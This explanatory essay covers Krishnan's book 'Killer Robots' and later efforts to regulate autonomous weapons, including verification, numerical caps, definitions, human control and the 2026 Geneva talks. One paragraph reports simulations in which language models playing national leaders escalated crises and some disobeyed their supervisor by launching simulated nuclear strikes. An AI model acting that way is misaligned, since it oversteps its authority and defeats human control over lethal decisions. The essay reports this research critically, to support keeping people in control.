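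Krishnan's 2013 essay added a proposal for international limits on autonomous weapons outside war zones, including in policing and domestic counterterrorism. He imagined police drones that circled constantly, spied on citizens and had authority to stun or kill anyone on a watch list. This proposal addresses the danger he feared most more directly than his others, but it would be among the hardest to enforce. A state that uses autonomous weapons on its own citizens may face little more than criticism, rather than the military response that attacking another state could provoke.

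### Doomsday systems

The last priority Krishnan named in the interview was to prevent "doomsday systems", which would retaliate automatically against any attack, and superintelligent computers that controlled weapons or other important functions of society. In the final chapter of his book, according to a reviewer, Krishnan had imagined swarms of killing machines turning on their creators. He called these dangers "very hypothetical" in 2010, but thought it was not too early to debate them.

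An automatic system is dangerous because a false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to check it. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, described a similar risk in *Predators or Plowshares* (2009). Rival states might station armed unmanned aircraft and submarines just outside each other's borders, ready to strike at short notice and shadowed by enemy machines. If these machines were autonomous, a mistake by one could trigger a war.

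Software could cause trouble without being superintelligent. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Both studies were simulations, and the models are now old, but the results support Krishnan's view that people should keep control of such decisions.

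### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Any of these rules would need verification, a way for parties to a treaty to check that the others are complying. Krishnan thought a treaty without verification would be irrelevant. He pointed to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for on-site inspections and which the Soviet Union violated on a massive scale.

Autonomy is unusually hard to verify. If a treaty allowed teleoperated weapons such as the Predator but banned those that choose their own targets, a software update could turn an allowed weapon into a banned one without any visible change. Inspectors would have to read the source code, and Krishnan did not expect any country to show them its secret military technology. Kendall makes the same point about the trigger, which in a modern weapon is usually a digital switch. A state can cheat by giving the machine some way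 to close the switch itself.

Inspectors have had to tell identical-looking weapons apart before. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned only the SS-20. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, but software gives off nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to work out what AI systems are doing by examining their internal workings, though Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

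Inspectors might instead look for signs of testing. Sparrow doubted this would work, because engineers could develop the software in a simulator and install it later. Mark Gubrud and Altmann were more hopeful in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics that Altmann helped to found. They argued that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials, which a state would struggle to hide. But a satellite photograph of a trial would not show whether a person or a program was choosing the targets. Someone who worked on the weapon would be a better source, and Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to require soldiers and citizens to report violations.

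### Counting machines instead

Krishnan suggested that a treaty could cap the number of military robots of a certain size, whether they were teleoperated or autonomous, which would avoid the need to measure autonomy. He thought this might be the most promising way to restrict such robots.

Suppose two rival states, Northland and Southland, agree that each may own 300 armed unmanned aircraft weighing between one and five tonnes. Each owns 300 but has only 100 crews, so it can fly only 100 at a time. Southland then secretly installs software that lets every aircraft find and attack targets without a crew. It can now send all 300 into battle at once, but inspectors still count 300 aircraft and correctly report that Southland is keeping the treaty.

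If Southland builds 60 more aircraft, the inspectors might catch it, because they can count airframes without knowing anything about the software. The cap also limits the harm from the cheating they missed, since Southland can convert no more than 300 aircraft without also hiding extra ones. Under a treaty that banned only autonomous aircraft, it could have built 3,000 teleoperated ones and converted them all overnight.

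But Southland could also build 5,000 aircraft of 900 kilograms each, just below the limit. The war in Ukraine has shown how much small drones matter, but lowering the limit would force inspectors to count machines small enough to hide in a garage. A cap on unmanned aircraft would also miss crewed ones, even though, as Kendall notes, a system with a human operator can still run in an autonomous mode.

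The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a precedent for numerical caps. It limited tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the treaty's verification measures resembled those of nuclear arms control. Krishnan did not think caps on robots were urgent in 2010, because armed forces could operate only a limited number of teleoperated machines at a time. The software update in the example removes that constraint.

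Sparrow preferred to limit the range and endurance of unmanned weapons, to stop them loitering near other countries. If states refused, he would ban armed machines from a zone around foreign territory in peacetime, or at least limit the destructive power of long-range ones. These rules have the same advantage as a cap, since fuel tanks and bombs are easier to inspect than code. Sparrow admitted that long range and endurance were among the main reasons armed forces wanted the machines.

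### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann wanted to ban autonomous weapons but allow teleoperated ones, an arrangement Krishnan thought inspectors could not check. They agreed with him that it was "virtually impossible" to prove that software had no autonomous option. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack.

Each operator's console would record what the operator saw, the operator's commands and the operator's hands on the controls. The state would keep this recording secret. A "glass box", a device whose design would be public, would compute a short code called a hash from the recording and store it with the time of the order. Changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different hash. A second glass box on the weapon would receive the hash from the console and log when the weapon fired. Inspectors from a treaty organisation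 would periodically collect the hashes, from which they could learn nothing about the attack itself.

Suppose a drone destroys a bus, and witnesses suspect that no person gave the order. The treaty organisation asks the state for its recording of the attack, computes the hash and compares it with the one already on file. If they match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The organisation then checks whether the operator's order came before the shot.

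The scheme would catch a state that invented a human decision after the event, but not one that used unregistered drones. A state at war might also refuse to hand over anything, though refusing would look suspicious. Even a genuine recording might show an operator approving whatever the machine suggested. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann tried requiring commanders to hold fire unless they could judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. A state could also keep the autonomous option hidden in the software until a major war. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger measures.

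Newer cryptographic methods can prove that a particular AI model produced a particular output without revealing the model, but they are slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites 803 seconds to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A state could compute such a proof after an attack, but the proof would not rule out other programs in the weapon.

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive weapons, on narrower terms than Krishnan's. The weapon would have to protect people from incoming missiles or shells that arrive too fast for a human to respond, and a person would have to supervise it. It could never engage human targets on its own. This would rule out an autonomous sentry gun that fires at intruders, whereas Krishnan considered guarding closed areas an acceptable role. Their rule is better because it depends on what the weapon shoots at, so no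 one has to decide whether a whole military operation is defensive.

They also noted that states regularly respect some bans that have no verification, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Krishnan was therefore too quick to call an unverified treaty irrelevant. But those weapons offer a modest advantage, and states would be much more tempted to cheat with a weapon that could win a battle.

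Kendall would give up on a ban and punish the people responsible for unlawful killings. Designers, testers, commanders and politicians would have a duty to ensure that a weapon complied with the law, and in some cases they would be liable even without fault. Such liability could cover accidents in which nobody broke a rule, a case that Krishnan's scheme of responsibility left out. Kendall's proposal still relies on governments to prosecute their own officials, even in Krishnan's worst case, where the government ordered the killing.

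### The definition dilemma

Krishnan also saw a dilemma in defining the military robots that a treaty would limit. If the definition is too broad, it covers weapons that states already own, such as cruise missiles, and they will refuse to sign. If it is too narrow, states will build weapons that fall just outside it.

Both problems have since appeared. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers landmines and missile defences that have existed for decades. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry adopted a very narrow definition, reserving the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This allowed Britain to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous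 weapons that requires them to be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood consider even this too broad, because falling debris from a missile interception can kill someone.

Krishnan proposed negotiating a series of treaties instead of a general definition, with one for armed unmanned aircraft of a certain size, another for ground vehicles, and so on. Lundgren and Wood similarly recommend a basic definition to which negotiators add details for each type of weapon and purpose. Separate treaties could define weapons by features that inspectors can see, such as weight and armament, but they would still leave gaps between categories. Altmann had warned that states might disagree over which armed drones counted as combat aircraft under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

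Krishnan expected separate treaties to be even harder to negotiate, or at least slower, because different armed forces want different machines. But talks on a single agreement have also been slow. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, states agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the talks will continue until 2028. Separate treaties would let states start with the weapons they disagree about least, so that a dispute over cruise missiles need not delay rules for sentry guns.

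## How was the book received, and how do its proposals compare with later rules?

Several other books on armed robots appeared in the same year as *Killer Robots*. The best known was *Wired for War* by P. W. Singer, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, who described for general readers how robots were changing war and the people who fight it. Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* set out his design for machines that obey the law of armed conflict. Krishnan had a narrower subject than Singer and, unlike Arkin, asked what states should allow rather than proposing a design.

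In September 2009 Jürgen Altmann and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro. They called for international discussion of a ban on armed autonomous machines, and of limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated ones. The total ban that Krishnan thought would fail already had academic supporters in the year his book was published.

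### What reviewers made of the book

On the publisher's page for Krishnan's book, Nikolas Gardner of the US Air War College calls it a "highly original survey". Publishers choose quotations to sell books, so this is weak evidence of how critics received it. The book also found readers outside military studies. *Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots* (Zwanenburg, 2010) reviewed it for the journal *Human Rights & Human Welfare* two years before Human Rights Watch took up the subject.

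Another reviewer praised the book's wide range of sources, from academic studies to military reports, and its attention to history. The reviewer also liked that Krishnan treated autonomous weapons as part of a change that would affect all of society, including jobs and the possible rights of robots, but found his attitude uncertain. Krishnan described the effectiveness of future robots with some enthusiasm, and thought that limited use might make war less lethal or in some circumstances even bring world peace. He also warned that the same technology could destroy life on Earth.

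These views are compatible, because someone who thinks a technology could save or end lives depending on the conditions has a good reason to regulate it, as Krishnan proposed. The uncertainty is a problem only if he never said which conditions lead to which outcome. His later interview with Dabringer is more specific on this than the reviewer's account of the book. In it, he named the roles, places and owners he thought acceptable.

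The most influential idea in these reviews came from Kanwar (2011), whose *Post-human humanitarian law* discussed Krishnan's book alongside other 2009 books by Singer, Arkin and William Boothby, whose book covered weapons law in general. Kanwar argued that the law should focus less on robots entering the battlefield than on "the gradual removal of humans" from it. Lawyers often speak of the "humanization" of the law of armed conflict, meaning that its rules increasingly protect individual people. Kanwar thought that autonomous weapons might turn the law towards "post-human" concerns.

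Kanwar's concern about removing humans from the choice of target changes which weapons look troubling. Krishnan counted both the cruise missile and the Predator as robots, but a person chooses the target of each, whereas no one does so for a sentry gun in automatic mode. The concern also extends to a case that Krishnan's definition of a robot leaves out. A pilot who bombs whatever a computer recommends without checking it is still flying the aircraft but has largely given up the decision.

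### What Human Rights Watch took from Krishnan

The clearest record of the book's influence is in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which cites *Killer Robots* in at least 18 notes and calls it "comprehensive" in one of them. Human Rights Watch's borrowings include basic definitions of autonomy, as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision, and of a fully autonomous weapon, as one that would identify targets and trigger itself.

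Human Rights Watch also used Krishnan's classification of the Phalanx, a naval gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles. He had classed the gun as having "pre-programmed autonomy" because it follows its instructions with very little variation. This supported Human Rights Watch's view that such guns were automatic and so fell short of the full autonomy it wanted to ban.

Human Rights Watch cited Krishnan as a sceptic about artificial intelligence. He had written that it was "still very much disputed" whether and when scientists could build a machine with human-like intelligence, and had called such a machine highly desirable but so far unattainable. A reviewer found a less cautious forecast in the book, that there would be human-level robots by 2030.

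The borrowed idea that mattered most for regulation was about military necessity, the principle that armies may use only the force they need to defeat the enemy. Krishnan warned that autonomous weapons might become so superior that, once they were common, armies would consider it necessary to use them. Machines could then dominate war, with "disastrous consequences". He wrote that preventing this might require governments to "restrict, or maybe even prohibit" the weapons from the beginning.

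This argument is legally weak because, as Human Rights Watch explained, military necessity does not excuse breaches of other rules. An army could not justify attacking a crowded market with robots by saying that robots were its best weapon. The argument is much stronger politically, because armies are reluctant to give up weapons they already depend on. A state that might accept limits on a prototype may therefore refuse them ten years later.

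The passage also shows that Human Rights Watch used the book selectively. Krishnan's article of the same year argued against a general ban, and the words "maybe even" do not amount to demanding one. None of the 18 notes cites his ideas for numerical caps, export controls or separate treaties. Human Rights Watch took evidence of the danger from Krishnan but recommended a different remedy, a binding treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, together with national laws and a code of conduct for roboticists.

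Some later rules resemble Krishnan's proposals, but that isn't evidence that he influenced them. The idea of keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, for example, follows so directly from the rule of distinction that others could have reached it without reading him.

### The campaign and the first rules

Human Rights Watch joined other organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began its public work in April 2013. The Pentagon had already issued a US policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The directive, revised in 2023, gives what is now the usual definition of autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

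The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The 2012 version exempted some supervised weapons from this senior approval if they protected bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack and did not select people as targets. Krishnan drew a similar distinction between defensive and offensive roles, but he wanted it to determine which weapons states could have at all, while the Pentagon used it to decide which weapons needed extra approval.

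International talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 states endorsed nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

China's position shows how much the effect of a ban depends on its definitions. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But a position paper it submitted that year listed five characteristics of such weapons, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A weapon with an off switch would not fit that description. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so the ban would restrict China very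 little.

The ICRC proposed a more demanding compromise in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict all others. States might limit them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. The proposal would also limit how long a weapon could operate, over what area and on what scale, and require that people be able to supervise it and switch it off.

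The ICRC and Krishnan both favoured partial rules, but they would treat some weapons in opposite ways. Krishnan would accept an autonomous gun that guards a closed border, because its role is defensive. The ICRC would prohibit the gun if it fires at people. Krishnan's most important rule would forbid an autonomous drone sent to destroy tanks in an empty desert, because its role is offensive, but the ICRC's proposal could allow it.

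### What happened in Geneva in 2026

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked their expert group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a draft that delegates revised from one session to the next. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number of supporters had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The same month, almost 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

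The CCW's review conference in November was the chance to turn this work into treaty negotiations. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia had already stopped the conference from adopting an agenda because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the week in informal sessions.

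Løvold, who favours a treaty, described how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By two o'clock on the last night, the draft said only that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The final text also leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

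The outcome in Geneva is consistent with Krishnan's prediction that a total ban would fail. But the draft that Russia rejected combined prohibitions with restrictions, which is much closer to what he recommended than a total ban is, so its failure is also awkward for him.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports far wider support in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, although its disarmament resolutions do not bind states. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. Their model would be the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions outside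 the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and put pressure on other countries, but it might not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

### Krishnan's proposals beside later texts

The table compares Krishnan's proposals with the ICRC's position, which is a recommendation to all states, and the Pentagon's directive, which binds only the US armed forces.

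| Issue | Krishnan | ICRC position (2021) | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Opposed; ban some offensive types (2009 article) | No; prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest | No |
| Offensive roles | Allow only defensive roles, away from civilians (interview) | No separate rule; limits on target, place, time and scale | Allowed, usually with senior approval |
| Human targets | Prefer targeting objects, but guarding closed areas is acceptable (interview and 2013 essay) | Prohibited | No ban, but senior approval needed |
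| Numerical caps | Possible for robots of a certain size (interview) | None | None |
| Export control | A regime modelled on the one for missiles (interview) | None | Existing US rules on arms transfers |
| Police use | International limits (2013 essay) | Not covered; the position concerns armed conflict | Not covered |
| Verification | Essential to any treaty (interview) | No inspection scheme | No outside inspection |

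Krishnan's concern about police use of autonomous weapons has gained support. In a later report, Human Rights Watch argues that these weapons threaten human rights, partly because it expects police as well as armies to use them. Human rights law applies in peacetime and is generally stricter about killing than the law of armed conflict. The CCW is poorly suited to this problem because its rules cover weapons in war.

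### Why the debate turned to human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Such control requires more than a human in the loop. If a program proposes 40 targets in ten minutes and an operator must approve each one, the operator has 15 seconds per target. An operator who sees little except a blurred image and the program's recommendation has hardly any chance to notice a mistake in that time.

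Suppose a commander launches a Harpy, an Israeli drone that patrols an area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys their source. She knows that the area contains an enemy air-defence battery and no civilians, and the drone can search for only half an hour. Nobody approves the final attack, yet she arguably has more control than the operator with the 40 targets. Her control depends on knowing what is in the area, because the Harpy, as Sharkey told Human Rights Watch, could not distinguish an air-defence system from a radar that the enemy had placed on a school. If she sent the drone over a town for a whole day, she could no longer be confident about what it would hit.

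This helps to explain why human control was more attractive to negotiators than the distinction between defence and offence. Kendall's warning that a defensive system can shoot at an airliner has a precedent. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which had the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The case also warns supporters of human control that people under pressure can make the same fatal mistake as a machine. The ship had a crew, and the Pentagon's investigation suggested that stress on them may have contributed significantly to the shootdown.

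Numerical caps suit negotiations between rivals who want to prevent either side from gaining a dangerous advantage, as when NATO and the Warsaw Pact limited their tanks. The CCW, by contrast, deals mainly with what weapons do to people. A cap would not help a civilian whom a permitted robot mistook for a soldier, whereas a rule about human control is at least aimed at that mistake. Caps would also have required states to agree on which robots to count, when they had trouble agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was.

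The vagueness of "human control" was also useful, because states could support the principle without first deciding how much control was enough, and campaigners could use it to argue for a ban on weapons under no human control. During the 2026 conference, the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Three days after the conference, its president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

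Broad agreement on the principle does not settle how much human control is enough. Under the American directive, a commander's decision to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets may count as an appropriate level of human judgment. Many campaigners would say that this commander has given up control, unless the limits on target, place and time are very tight. Either standard would also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot tell what an operator understood when approving an attack.
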